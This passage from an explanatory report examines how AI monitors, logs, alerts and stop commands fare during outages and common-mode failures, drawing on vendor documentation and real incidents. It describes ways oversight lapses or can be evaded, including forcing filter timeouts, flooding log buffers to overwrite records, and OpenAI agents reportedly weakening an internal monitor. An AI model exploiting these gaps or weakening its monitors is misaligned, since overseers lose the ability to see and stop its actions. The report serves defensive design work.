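# Whether AI oversight and shutdown mechanisms survive infrastructure outages and common-mode failures

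## What AI oversight depends on, and the ways it can fail

AI oversight means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. It consists of software, including filters, monitors, logs and commands that halt a system, and people who read the alerts and decide how to respond. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses the word "control" in much the same sense, to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop.

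Outages can disrupt AI oversight because information about the AI has to reach a monitor or a person, and an instruction has to travel back. Both steps depend on electricity, networks, data centres and login systems, often the same ones the AI uses. When several components fail through one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure. For example, a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket, so neither can back up the other. An AI and its monitor can fail together in this way, as can two safeguards meant to cover for each other.

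*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent at work inside a generic AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. On that definition, a safeguard that recovers from an outage too late to prevent such harm has failed, so when it recovers matters as much as whether it survives.

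### One action, from check to stop command

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human involvement. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's log of misbehaviour by its own agents.

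The command first goes through a live monitor, a filter or classifier that checks an AI's input, output or action before it takes effect. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a separate AI model does this. It makes a quick yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about the commands that check flags. Shell commands and web requests go through the classifier, while file reads and edits inside the project folder skip it. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the default covers the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team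 plans, so many people now work with this check without having chosen it.

If the deletion is among the 17%, a log should contain a record of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends logging every action and every handoff between agents under an identity that belongs to one running copy. Without that, investigators may be unable to tell which of several identical agents was responsible for the deletion.

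A delayed monitor examines such records after the activity. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical one from what developers have published. An AI monitor reads the session, including the agent's written reasoning, and flags possible problems. A further stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest, and a small team reads a minority of the cases. Around 30 minutes pass between detection and review, and by then the agent's code may already be in the company's codebase.

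Oversight next depends on an alert to bring the case to a person. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the monitoring extended to all internal uses involving tools.

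The person who reads the alert can send a stop command, which halts an AI system or removes its access. The command works only if it arrives. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the company's research infrastructure that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, Control Room receives the job's ID. When the job next requests model output, the software that serves the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store, in the permission check. OpenAI's monitors can also pause a job without waiting for a person.

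Carlucci and colleagues list a stop command that comes too late among their main hazards. They give two causes that don't involve a broken part: the organisation takes too long to decide, or the warning sits in a queue. An outage would lengthen both delays. They also found that public documents mention an authority to pause or restrict an agent without naming who holds it, though the companies may well have settled this internally.

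### What each part runs on

Much of this chain typically runs in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Providers group their data centres into geographic areas called regions. Each region contains availability zones, which consist of one or more separate data centres. Zones isolate faults in power, network and hardware, as the analyst firm theCUBE Research points out, but they share regional control systems, identity services and DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. A failure in one of these shared systems can therefore disrupt every zone in the region.

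Providers also divide each service into a control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources and permissions, and a data plane, which does the service's regular work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* assigns launching a virtual machine to the control plane and the running machine itself to the data plane. Control planes have more components, so they are more likely to fail. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* explains that the control plane of AWS's machine-rental service can fail without affecting any machine already running. Engineers call this static stability.

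If an outage disables a cloud provider's control plane but not its data plane, a web shop can stay open, but an AI agent may also keep running when its operators need to stop it. An agent that is already running may need only the data plane, while operators need the control plane to delete its machine or withdraw its permissions. AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* advises customers to build their emergency mechanisms on data-plane functions whenever they can.

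Oversight also depends on the identity provider, the service that verifies who or what is logging in and issues credentials. If it goes down, people and software that already hold valid credentials keep their access, but authorized users who need new ones are locked out.

The table below is for a typical cloud-hosted coding agent. Its entries are based on how the parts work, not on a survey of companies. They would differ for a firm that writes logs to a local disk, for example.

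| Part | Power | Network | Region | Identity provider | Model-serving software | Staff tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Yes | Between the model and the machine it acts on | Where the model runs, and where the agent's machine runs | At the start, and when credentials expire | Yes | No |
| Live monitor | Yes | To receive each action and return a verdict | Often the agent's own | To accept requests from the agent's software | Yes, if the monitor is an AI model | Only to pass a case to a person |
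| Log | Yes | To carry records to storage | Where the storage is | For permission to write | No | Only for reading |
| Delayed monitor | Yes | To fetch the records | The log's, and its own | For permission to read | Yes, if the monitor is an AI model | No |
| Alert to a person | Yes, at the person's end too | Yes | Where the alerting service runs | For the person to log in and open the case | No | Paging, chat, case files |
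| Stop command | Yes | From the sender to the place that enforces it | Where the enforcing system runs | To prove that the sender may stop the job | Yes, if the command works by refusing model output | Administrator's console |

Every row includes power, network, a working region and the identity provider. Carlucci and colleagues have the same overlap in their model, where the company's platform engineering function supplies both the agent's computing power, files and network access and the monitors' detection and logging systems. They assume that this function stays stable during a coding task. They tried a scenario in which the control infrastructure degrades, but dropped it because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. That choice is fair for a study of how safeguards erode in normal use, but it leaves the outage case unexamined.

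### What happens when a check is missing

Designers can decide in advance whether an activity continues or stops when its check is unavailable. Under a fail-open design, the activity continues unchecked, just as cars can drive freely through a car park if the barrier stays up when the ticket machine breaks. Under a fail-closed design, the barrier stays down and the activity stops.

Neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed design is always safer. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a safe state, which is a condition people can leave it in without harm resulting. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose applies them, and a train stopped on a protected track is in a safe state. A door that stays locked when the power fails is fail-closed, but it is not fail-safe if there is a fire and people are inside. Some systems have no safe state they can reach quickly.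 An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, as a twin-engine aircraft does on one engine.

Control Room is fail-closed. According to 凤凰网, if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the serving software refuses all the model requests that Control Room governs until it is restored. A fault in this one central system can therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier-model research, a risk the company evidently accepts. Research jobs are a favourable case, since pausing an experiment mostly just delays it. An agent halfway through moving a customer's database may have no convenient stopping point. Banks face this problem as they hand operational work to AI. *When banking AI meets cloud failure* (Sandle, 2026) argues that resilience in banking has to include keeping the AI under control when the infrastructure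 around it breaks, as well as keeping the model accurate.

### The four states

At any moment, the AI and its oversight can each be up or down. Oversight counts as up only if the whole chain works for the job at hand. A delayed monitor that flags every bad action is of little use in an emergency if the alert never reaches anyone.

| AI | Oversight | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Normal operation: the deletion meets the monitor, leaves a record and can lead to a stop command |
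| Down | Up | Users lose the service; staff can read the records and decide when to restart |
| Down | Down | Nothing acts and nobody watches; harmless if stopping was a safe state and nothing is still in motion |
| Up | Down | The AI acts while nobody can see it, or nobody can stop it |

The case in the last row is the dangerous one because it produces unmonitored time, when the AI acts while its monitor is not working. Any mistake or misconduct in that time continues until someone notices it by other means. A well-behaved agent may do no damage, but an AI does not have to be hostile to be dangerous. The 17% in Anthropic's test were actions that an agent took while trying to be helpful.

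By contrast, when one power cut stops the agent and every monitor together, the branches stay unchanged. A total outage can therefore be safer than a small fault in the alerting service that no user notices. The fail-closed design applies this by deliberately stopping the AI when oversight fails.

If an AI depends on everything its oversight depends on, then any outage that takes down the oversight also takes down the AI. The AI can keep running without oversight only if the oversight depends on something the AI does not need, or if the oversight fails in a way this condition does not cover.

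### Three routes into the dangerous state

**Oversight depends on something the AI does not.** Staff tools are the clearest example in the table, because the agent never needs the paging service or the administrator's console. Logins are a less obvious example. If the login service fails, the agent may still hold a credential that is good for hours, while the engineer who wants to stop it cannot log in. Backups can cause the same problem. If the agent can move to another region and the monitor cannot, losing the first region stops the monitor but not the agent.

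Moving a monitor to a different cloud protects it from the AI's outages but exposes it to outages of its own. The two will go down together less often, though how much less depends on the causes they still share, and the monitor will sometimes go down while the AI is still running. When that happens, a fail-closed link interrupts the AI's service, while a fail-open link lets the AI run unmonitored.

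**The AI recovers first.** A failure that stops both the AI and its oversight is harmless only while both are down. Suppose a power cut stops everything at 10:00, the agent resumes its saved task at 10:20, and monitoring returns at 11:05. The agent then works unwatched for 45 minutes. Comparing A and O does not rule this out, because the comparison covers what each side needs, not how quickly each restarts. A fail-closed live monitor would hold the agent back until 11:05. A delayed monitor would not, because the agent never waits for it, and the monitor can review those 45 minutes later only if the logs exist.

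**Effects already in motion continue after both have stopped.** Control Room acts by refusing a job's next request to the model. This does not by itself stop a script that the agent started a minute earlier on another machine, or a payment order already in a bank's queue. Other agents may also continue. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent, but the sub-agents it launched and gave work to keep running, invisible and ungoverned. Staff would then believe that the AI was down when part of it was still running.

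Their first remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor signals its sub-agents to stop when it stops itself. This should work in an orderly shutdown, but it depends on the signal arriving, and a supervisor that has just lost power can't send one. Their fallback is a time limit on each sub-agent, similar to a lease, which is permission to run that expires unless renewed. The time limit needs no message from the supervisor, but the sub-agent keeps running until the limit is reached.

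## Live filters and monitors when the checking service is down

A live monitor works only if its verdict arrives before the AI's output or action takes effect. Google sells one, Model Armor, to customers who run its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a request goes through the filter twice:

1. An application sends a prompt to the platform that runs Gemini.
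2. The platform calls Model Armor, which compares the prompt with the customer's rules on matters such as harassment, dangerous content and attempts to hijack the model.
3. If the prompt passes, Gemini writes a response.
4. The platform calls Model Armor again, this time with the response.
5. The application receives the response, or a notice that the filter blocked it.

Customers can also set the filter to inspect traffic without blocking it. This is the default when they switch the filter on for a whole project from the command line, so some customers' filters block nothing even when they are working.

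At steps 2 and 4, the platform has to wait for a response from Model Armor, which may accept the text, reject it, return an error or not respond. A slow filter and one that is down look the same from outside, so software usually sets a timeout, after which it treats the verdict as missing. A shorter timeout reduces how long users wait when the filter is slow, but produces more missing verdicts. The software can try again or ask a second checker, but if those attempts also fail, it has to either block the request or let it through.

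### What happens by default

Google's platform skips the Model Armor filter and lets the request through if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

An error in the customer's own settings can stop traffic that a filter outage would not. If the platform sends a request to a region that lacks the customer's template, which is a saved set of filter rules, the request fails. The blocking mode also still reports permission and quota errors. This makes some sense, since customers can correct their own settings but can't repair Google's filter.

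The protection that remains when Model Armor fails depends on how the customer set it up. If the customer has configured the platform's own safety filters and also applied Model Armor to the whole project, both checks run, so the platform's filters should still work during a Model Armor outage. If a request specifies its own Model Armor template, the platform doesn't apply its filters. An outage would then probably leave only the model's training to prevent a harmful answer, though Google doesn't explicitly describe this case.

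Microsoft made the same basic choice for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* said that a request would still complete without filtering if the filter was down or couldn't finish in time. In April 2026, *Content filtering overview* stated the same rule in almost the same words. The application receives the usual success code and the model's text, along with an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

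Microsoft advises customers to check for that object. An application that does so can withhold the text, and so fail closed even though Microsoft's default is to fail open. An application that reads only the text will show it to the user as if it had passed the filter. The 2024 page's example of a failed filter puts the error in a field named `content_filter_result`, while the newer page's example uses `content_filter_results`. If the service's real output changed in the same way, code that looks for the old name would miss the error.

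This kind of warning works for text, because the application can still discard a response before anyone reads it. It is much less useful for an agent's action, which may have already changed something by the time the warning arrives. Microsoft's newer guardrails for agents can check the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in mid-2026. Microsoft's overview of these guardrails doesn't cover what happens to a proposed tool call if the classifier is down.

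Claude Code's auto mode takes the opposite approach. If the classifier gives no verdict on an action, the software denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", as Anthropic puts it. The details vary with the fault:

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded, times out or can't be reached | Blocks the action; the agent usually tries again |
| Anthropic's server is meant to review the action but returns no verdict | Blocks the action, and stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row |
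| The server doesn't offer reviews for this session | Sends its own request to a classifier instead |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and the software can't shorten it | Asks the user, if one is present; otherwise doesn't run the action |
| The user's login token has expired | Renews the token and repeats the classifier request once |
| The classifier is down when a sub-agent hands in its report | Delivers the report with a note to verify the work |

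Before version 2.1.216, according to Anthropic, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it would normally have checked until the token was renewed. This was inconvenient, but a fail-open rule could have let those actions run unchecked without the user noticing.

The last row of the table is an exception to the fail-closed rule. The classifier reviews a sub-agent after it finishes because hostile instructions in a file or web page may have hijacked it partway through its task. If that review can't happen, the main agent still receives the report, with only the note as a warning. The risk is reduced because the classifier had to approve each of the sub-agent's riskier actions.

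Failing closed is practical for Anthropic's agent partly because much of its work doesn't need a verdict from the checking service. File reads, searches and project edits continue during an outage, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, and the agent mainly loses shell commands and network access. If a chatbot's filter fails closed, however, the user gets no answer at all. This may be why Google and Microsoft chose differently, although neither company gives that reason.

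Claude Code also separates a missing verdict from a refusal. Anthropic documents different messages for the two because the agent should look for a safer way to do the task after a refusal, but can wait and try again after a missing verdict. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an agent running without a user interface keeps working after repeated refusals, with the refused actions blocked, whereas the earlier design ended the process. However, ten responses in a row without a verdict end the run.

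Filters can fail intermittently rather than completely. On 27 October 2026 at 16:31 UTC, the network company Cloudflare began investigating intermittent failures of unsafe-topic detection in AI Security for Apps, its product for screening traffic to customers' AI applications. It listed the problem as identified three minutes later (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026). Cloudflare did not specify in either status entry whether the affected prompts were let through or blocked. An intermittent fault is harder for customers to spot than a complete one, because the filter may screen a test prompt correctly and still fail on others.

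### How much unmonitored time results

Suppose a model is up 99.5% of the time and its monitor 99.0%. These figures are only an illustration. A year has 8,760 hours, so the model is down for about 44 of them and the monitor for about 88. The AI's unmonitored time depends on how far these hours overlap:

unmonitored hours = hours the monitor is down − hours both are down

If the AI and its monitor fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.010 of the year, which is about 26 minutes. The AI is up without its monitor for 0.995 × 0.010 of the year, or about 87 hours. A fail-open design leaves the AI running unmonitored during those hours. With a fail-closed design, they become downtime instead, so users can reach the service 0.995 × 0.990 = 98.5% of the time.

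Now suppose the monitor is down whenever the model is, perhaps because both run in one data centre. The monitor still has 88 hours of downtime, but the model is also down for 44 of them, so unmonitored time falls to about 44 hours.

| | Failures are independent | Monitor is down whenever the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open: service available | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fail-open: unmonitored time per year | 87 hours | 44 hours |
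| Fail-closed: service available | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Fail-closed: unmonitored time per year | None, if the block works | None, if the block works |

A monitor isn't needed while the AI is down, so failures that take down both at once reduce the time the AI runs unmonitored. A backup, by contrast, has to work when the main system fails. For a monitor, independent failures are almost the worst case, leaving the AI unmonitored for 87 hours, compared with 88 if the two never failed at the same time.

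This benefit assumes that the monitor's total downtime stays at 88 hours, as it does in both columns. If an operator moves the monitor into the model's data centre and the monitor keeps all its old faults, the model's outages add to them. The monitor is then up only 98.5% of the time, and unmonitored time is still 87 hours. Sharing helps only when it removes some of the monitor's separate failures, such as outages at another cloud provider it previously depended on.

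Claude Code's server-side review comes close to the favourable case. Anthropic's server checks the agent's actions as part of the same requests that produce them. If those requests fail entirely, the agent has no new actions to propose, so the missing check does no harm. If only the review fails, Claude Code blocks the action.

The averages also don't show whether the downtime comes in one long outage or many short ones. Staff would probably notice a single outage of three and a half days and could pause the AI by hand, but they might miss thousands of timeouts of a few seconds each, which could add up to the same total. Timeouts may also be most common at busy times, when more requests go through per hour. Someone could also try to cause them. If unusually long or numerous prompts slowed Microsoft's filter past its deadline, the rule as written would let them through unfiltered. This is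 inferred from the documentation, not from a reported attack.

Outages matter more when the monitor is better. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overstepping actions. If a fail-open monitor with that miss rate watched an agent that oversteps at a steady pace, the 87 unmonitored hours would raise the year's total of missed actions by only about 5%, because the monitor already misses so many. If the monitor missed only 1%, the same 87 hours would double the total. The 5% is rough because the test was small, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure.

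### When the check causes the outage

The case against failing closed is that a broken check can bring down everything behind it. Google Cloud had such an outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Requests to Google Cloud go through Service Control, which checks whether each one is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to it. The code could not handle blank fields, but the rollout didn't reveal this because no policy had yet triggered that part of the code. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly around the world, and customers' requests failed.

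Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new checks and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's first analysis, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces. One large region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all needed. Some products took even longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), an outage-tracking record, lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours 27 minutes.

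The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Google's remedy was to restructure Service Control so that its functionality "is isolated and fails open", meaning that it can still serve a request if a check fails. Google also promised to improve its testing so that software handles errors correctly and, where necessary, fails open. To make a worldwide failure less likely, it said it would roll out global data changes gradually, with time to catch problems, and keep new features in critical software off by default.

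This is good evidence that a fail-closed check can do serious damage, but it doesn't settle whether an AI monitor should fail closed. If a quota check is missing for an hour, some customers may exceed their allowance, which is usually a much smaller problem than an agent deleting a database while nobody checks its commands. Google's gradual rollouts would help AI monitors whether they fail open or closed, since a faulty update to a filter's rules could also spread everywhere within seconds.

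Google restored service by turning off the failing check. A company whose AI monitor fails closed and blocks all its customers will face strong pressure to do the same. If its staff hurriedly turn off the monitor, the AI's actions will go through unchecked. The company would do better to decide beforehand who may bypass the monitor and which of the AI's actions must stay blocked while it is bypassed.

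### Monitors that answer wrongly

Fail-open and fail-closed rules apply only when a verdict is missing, so neither takes effect if a monitor keeps returning verdicts but they get worse.

AI models themselves have failed in this way. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced this to three infrastructure bugs. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. A faulty server configuration corrupted some output. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for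 a particular chip, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next words.

The compiler bug is the most relevant to monitoring because it affected more than one model. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* lists separate fixes for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September. The fault was in serving software that both models shared.

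A monitor that runs on the same software as the model it checks might degrade along with it. This is an inference, because Anthropic's postmortem doesn't cover this and Claude Code's auto mode didn't exist at the time. The classifier in auto mode is itself a Claude model, by default Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the software usually falls back to the model that runs the agent. The agent and its monitor can then be the same model, probably on the same serving software, so a fault like the compiler bug could make the agent more likely to err and the monitor less likely to catch the error.

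The classifier's two-stage design could make this worse. If a fault in word selection changed "block" to "allow" at the quick first check, no later step would correct it.

There is also reason to expect less overlap, because the 2025 bugs affected only some requests, depending on where each one went. If a routing error hit 16% of the agent's requests and, independently, 16% of the monitor's, both would be affected in fewer than 3% of cases. Failures may overlap more when the review takes place within the agent's own model request, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to tell.

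Such a fault can last much longer than an ordinary outage. The Sonnet 4 problem ran from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic status* (2025). A monitor with such a fault would keep returning verdicts and record no downtime. Operators could check for the problem by regularly sending the monitor actions whose correct verdict they already know, and treating wrong answers as an outage.

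Sharing components between an AI and its monitor helps when a power cut stops both together, but not when one software bug impairs the judgement of both. An operator could get some of the benefits of both sharing and separation by running the monitor in the same data centre as the AI, but with a different model and serving software.

An AI and its monitor can also share permissions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks.

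## Logs, telemetry and alerts

If a live monitor misses a harmful action, people usually find out about it from the records it leaves behind. Suppose the coding agent deletes the wrong branches at 10:00 and the live monitor lets it. The record of the deletion then has to get through six steps before a person hears about it:

1. The machine where the agent acts writes the record.
2. A local buffer holds it until the machine can send it.
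3. A collector gathers records from many machines and forwards them.
4. A storage system keeps them.
5. A delayed monitor reads them and flags the deletion.
6. An alerting service contacts the person on call.

An outage along the logging path can delay or lose records, and some faults deliver them twice. A monitor that receives no records raises no alerts, so staff see the same thing they would see if the agent had done nothing wrong.

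### What an outage does at each step

Later steps can't recover a record that the machine never wrote. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's platform for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative actions for almost four weeks in 2025, including some that concerned the agents' own authentication and logging settings. Trend Micro describes a similar gap in its security software. If a faulty sensor fails to start, the computer sends no telemetry (the records and measurements that software reports to a central system), and it doesn't fill in the missing period after the repair.

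If the machine writes the record but can't send it, the buffer turns a loss into a delay, at least until it fills up.

Duplicates usually arise between the buffer and the collector. A sender that gets no confirmation sends its records again, because the first copies may not have arrived. Splunk, which makes software for searching logs, warns of duplicates from a Microsoft activity feed that delivers each item at least once. Duplicates do little harm if every record has a unique ID, but without one, a single deletion could look like two.

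Late records can cause errors at the storage step. In Microsoft's Log Analytics, the main timestamp on a sign-in record gives the time the record arrived, and Microsoft points customers to a different field for the time of the sign-in. Suppose the deletion happens at 10:00, but an outage delays its record until 14:00. A monitor that searches by arrival time will find the record but may date the deletion four hours too late. A monitor that searches each hour by event time will already have checked 10:00 to 11:00, so it will miss the deletion unless it searches that hour again.

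The delayed monitor can also stop working while the records remain safe. On Saturday 24 January 2026, a task that fed Microsoft 365 records into a security monitoring service stopped working properly, according to WatchGuard's *2026-01-24* (2026). WatchGuard fixed it 56 hours later. Customers lost only some detections because Microsoft's built-in alerts took another route.

An alert can be lost in delivery even after the monitor raises it. Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* describes an outage of just under an hour in which the monitoring company couldn't deliver its customers' alerts. It later replayed most of them, but not the queued PagerDuty pages and Slack messages, because it judged that it was too late to act on them. That is reasonable for an alert about a briefly slow server, but someone would still need to see an alert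 about a deletion by an agent.

### How long a buffer lasts

The time until a buffer overflows depends on its size and on how quickly records arrive:

time until loss = buffer size ÷ (records per second × size of each record)

Suppose a machine that runs several agents has a 1 GB buffer and produces 50 records a second, each of 2,000 bytes. It fills 100,000 bytes a second, so the buffer lasts 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. If it then overwrites the oldest records, longer outages have these results:

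| Time without uploads | Records lost for good |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | None, but they arrive late |
| 4 hours 22 minutes, as long as OpenAI's outage of December 2024 | The first 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 6 hours 52 minutes, as long as AWS's network congestion of December 2021 | The first 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 3 days | Everything except the last 2 hours 47 minutes |

The machine's figures are invented, and the two real outages are used only to give realistic lengths. The logging rate may also rise during an outage, because software that can't reach a service often logs an error at every attempt. At ten times the rate, the same buffer would last under 17 minutes.

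When a log buffer fills up, overwriting the oldest records keeps the machine's recent activity but may erase the action that started the trouble. Discarding new records keeps the earlier activity but loses what happened later. If the oldest records are overwritten, someone could hide an action by producing enough harmless records to push out the incriminating one. A power cut also erases any buffer held in memory.

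The backlog also takes time to clear. If an outage fills the buffer with 500,000 records and the collector then accepts 150 records a second from this machine, 50 of those are new and 100 come from the backlog, so the monitor catches up after about 83 minutes. If the agent is already working again, the monitor is behind throughout.

Some buffers are far smaller. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has an audit system that can record activity on a machine. By default, the kernel queues only 64 records for the program that stores them, according to the manual page *auditctl(8)*. If that program stops reading while records arrive at 50 a second, the queue fills in 1.3 seconds. The kernel then waits up to a minute for space before treating the problem as a failure.

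### Four outages along the path

Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs in September 2024. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the company's incident review. A change meant to fix a limit in Microsoft's logging service could stop a log-collecting program from uploading records. The program still gathered records and saved them on the local disk, and restarting it let it upload them. But where the local store had filled up, the program had already overwritten the oldest records, and Microsoft couldn't recover them.

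The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024). Microsoft detected it on 5 September and had a workaround in place by 19 September, but some logs remained incomplete until 3 October. The affected logs included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, so customers couldn't see some of the sign-ins to their own systems. Alerts that relied on those records may not have gone off.

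Ferreira, summarising the review in *Multiple Services*, notes that customer-facing services stayed up throughout. An AI agent on those services could therefore have kept working while part of its record disappeared. Microsoft said it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and received no notice, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Customers who were sent a notice could easily miss it, because only global administrators and designated privacy readers could open it, according to cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024).

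AWS's engineers lost the ability to monitor the network on 7 December 2021. According to AWS (2021), its monitoring, internal DNS and part of its control plane ran on an internal network, separate from the one that carries customers' applications. At 7:30 AM Pacific time, an automatic increase in one service's capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices between the two networks. Failed connections led to more attempts, and a hidden flaw kept the software from slowing its retries as it should have.

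AWS's engineers immediately lost real-time monitoring data and had to work from logs. They found DNS errors in the logs and moved DNS traffic off the congested links by 9:28 AM. This helped, but the congestion continued and they still had no monitoring data. The network devices fully recovered at 2:22 PM, after 6 hours 52 minutes. AWS blames the slow repair partly on the missing data and partly on its deployment tools, which ran on the same internal network.

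Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but their owners received delayed data from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which never captured a small amount of it. AWS's engineers switched off event delivery in another service, EventBridge, for two hours to relieve the network, and EventBridge's backlog lasted until 6:40 PM. If a company had used those events to start its delayed monitor, its agents could have worked all afternoon before the monitor caught up. Customers also couldn't open support cases for most of the day.

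PagerDuty's outage on 28 August 2025 affected the last step in alerting, where its service receives alerts from other software and contacts the staff on call. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) traces the fault to a new feature for auditing how customers use their API keys, the credentials their software logs in with. The feature opened a new connection to Kafka, the queue that carries messages between PagerDuty's services, for every request instead of using a single connection. It opened up to 4.2 million connections an hour, until Kafka ran out of memory.

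The first incident lasted from 03:53 to 10:10 UTC. For 38 minutes at its peak, PagerDuty rejected about 95% of the events that customers' software sent through its API. Over a longer period, around 23% of notifications were at least five minutes late, and some chat messages arrived twice. PagerDuty says it didn't completely drop any notifications, but an event it rejected could only become a notification if the sender tried again. Pingoru's *Honeycomb.io incident* (2025), a copy of another monitoring company's status notice, records about an hour and a half in which some alerts didn't reach customers.

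PagerDuty's engineers received 19 urgent pages, 18 of them about webhooks, which are automatic messages to other software. These alerts hid the signs of trouble in the main API. The public status page showed no updates for the first two hours, so customers had little information. The team behind the auditing feature didn't know the feature had caused the outage. Once the system looked stable, they extended it from 25% to 75% of traffic, and Kafka failed again at 16:38. The second incident ended at 20:24, though the engineers had limited most of the harm to customers within 50 minutes.

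During an outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024, the alerts worked but the repair tools didn't. OpenAI runs its models on clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company rolled out a new telemetry service to measure the Kubernetes control plane in more detail. The service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, which failed in most of the large clusters.

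Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 PM Pacific time. By 3:16, when customers first had problems, the engineers knew the cause. The fix was to remove the telemetry service, but they needed the overloaded control plane to do that. They regained access to it by shrinking clusters, blocking some requests and adding capacity. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 PM, more than four hours after customers first had problems.

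The engineers could not see how far the damage would spread. OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, which needed the control plane. Each machine had stored recent DNS answers, so services kept working for up to 20 minutes and looked healthy while the rollout continued. OpenAI's checks monitored those services but did not monitor the underlying clusters closely enough. While the stored answers lasted, models could still answer requests, but engineers were losing the control plane they would have used to remove those models.

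Three of these four outages began with a change to record-keeping software. A company that adds AI monitoring to all its machines takes a similar risk. Testing and gradual rollouts reduce that risk only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI tested its change on a cluster too small to show the problem, while PagerDuty started with 1% of traffic but didn't monitor Kafka's memory closely enough.

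### Continuing without a record, or stopping

When logging fails, an operator can let the AI continue without a record or stop it until logging returns. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, covers this choice in control AU-5, which requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time and to decide what else to do. The table applies AU-5's options to an AI agent, although NIST wrote them for information systems in general.

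| Response to a logging failure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff and do nothing more | Continues | Incomplete until someone repairs the fault |
| Overwrite the oldest records | Continues | Keeps only recent activity |
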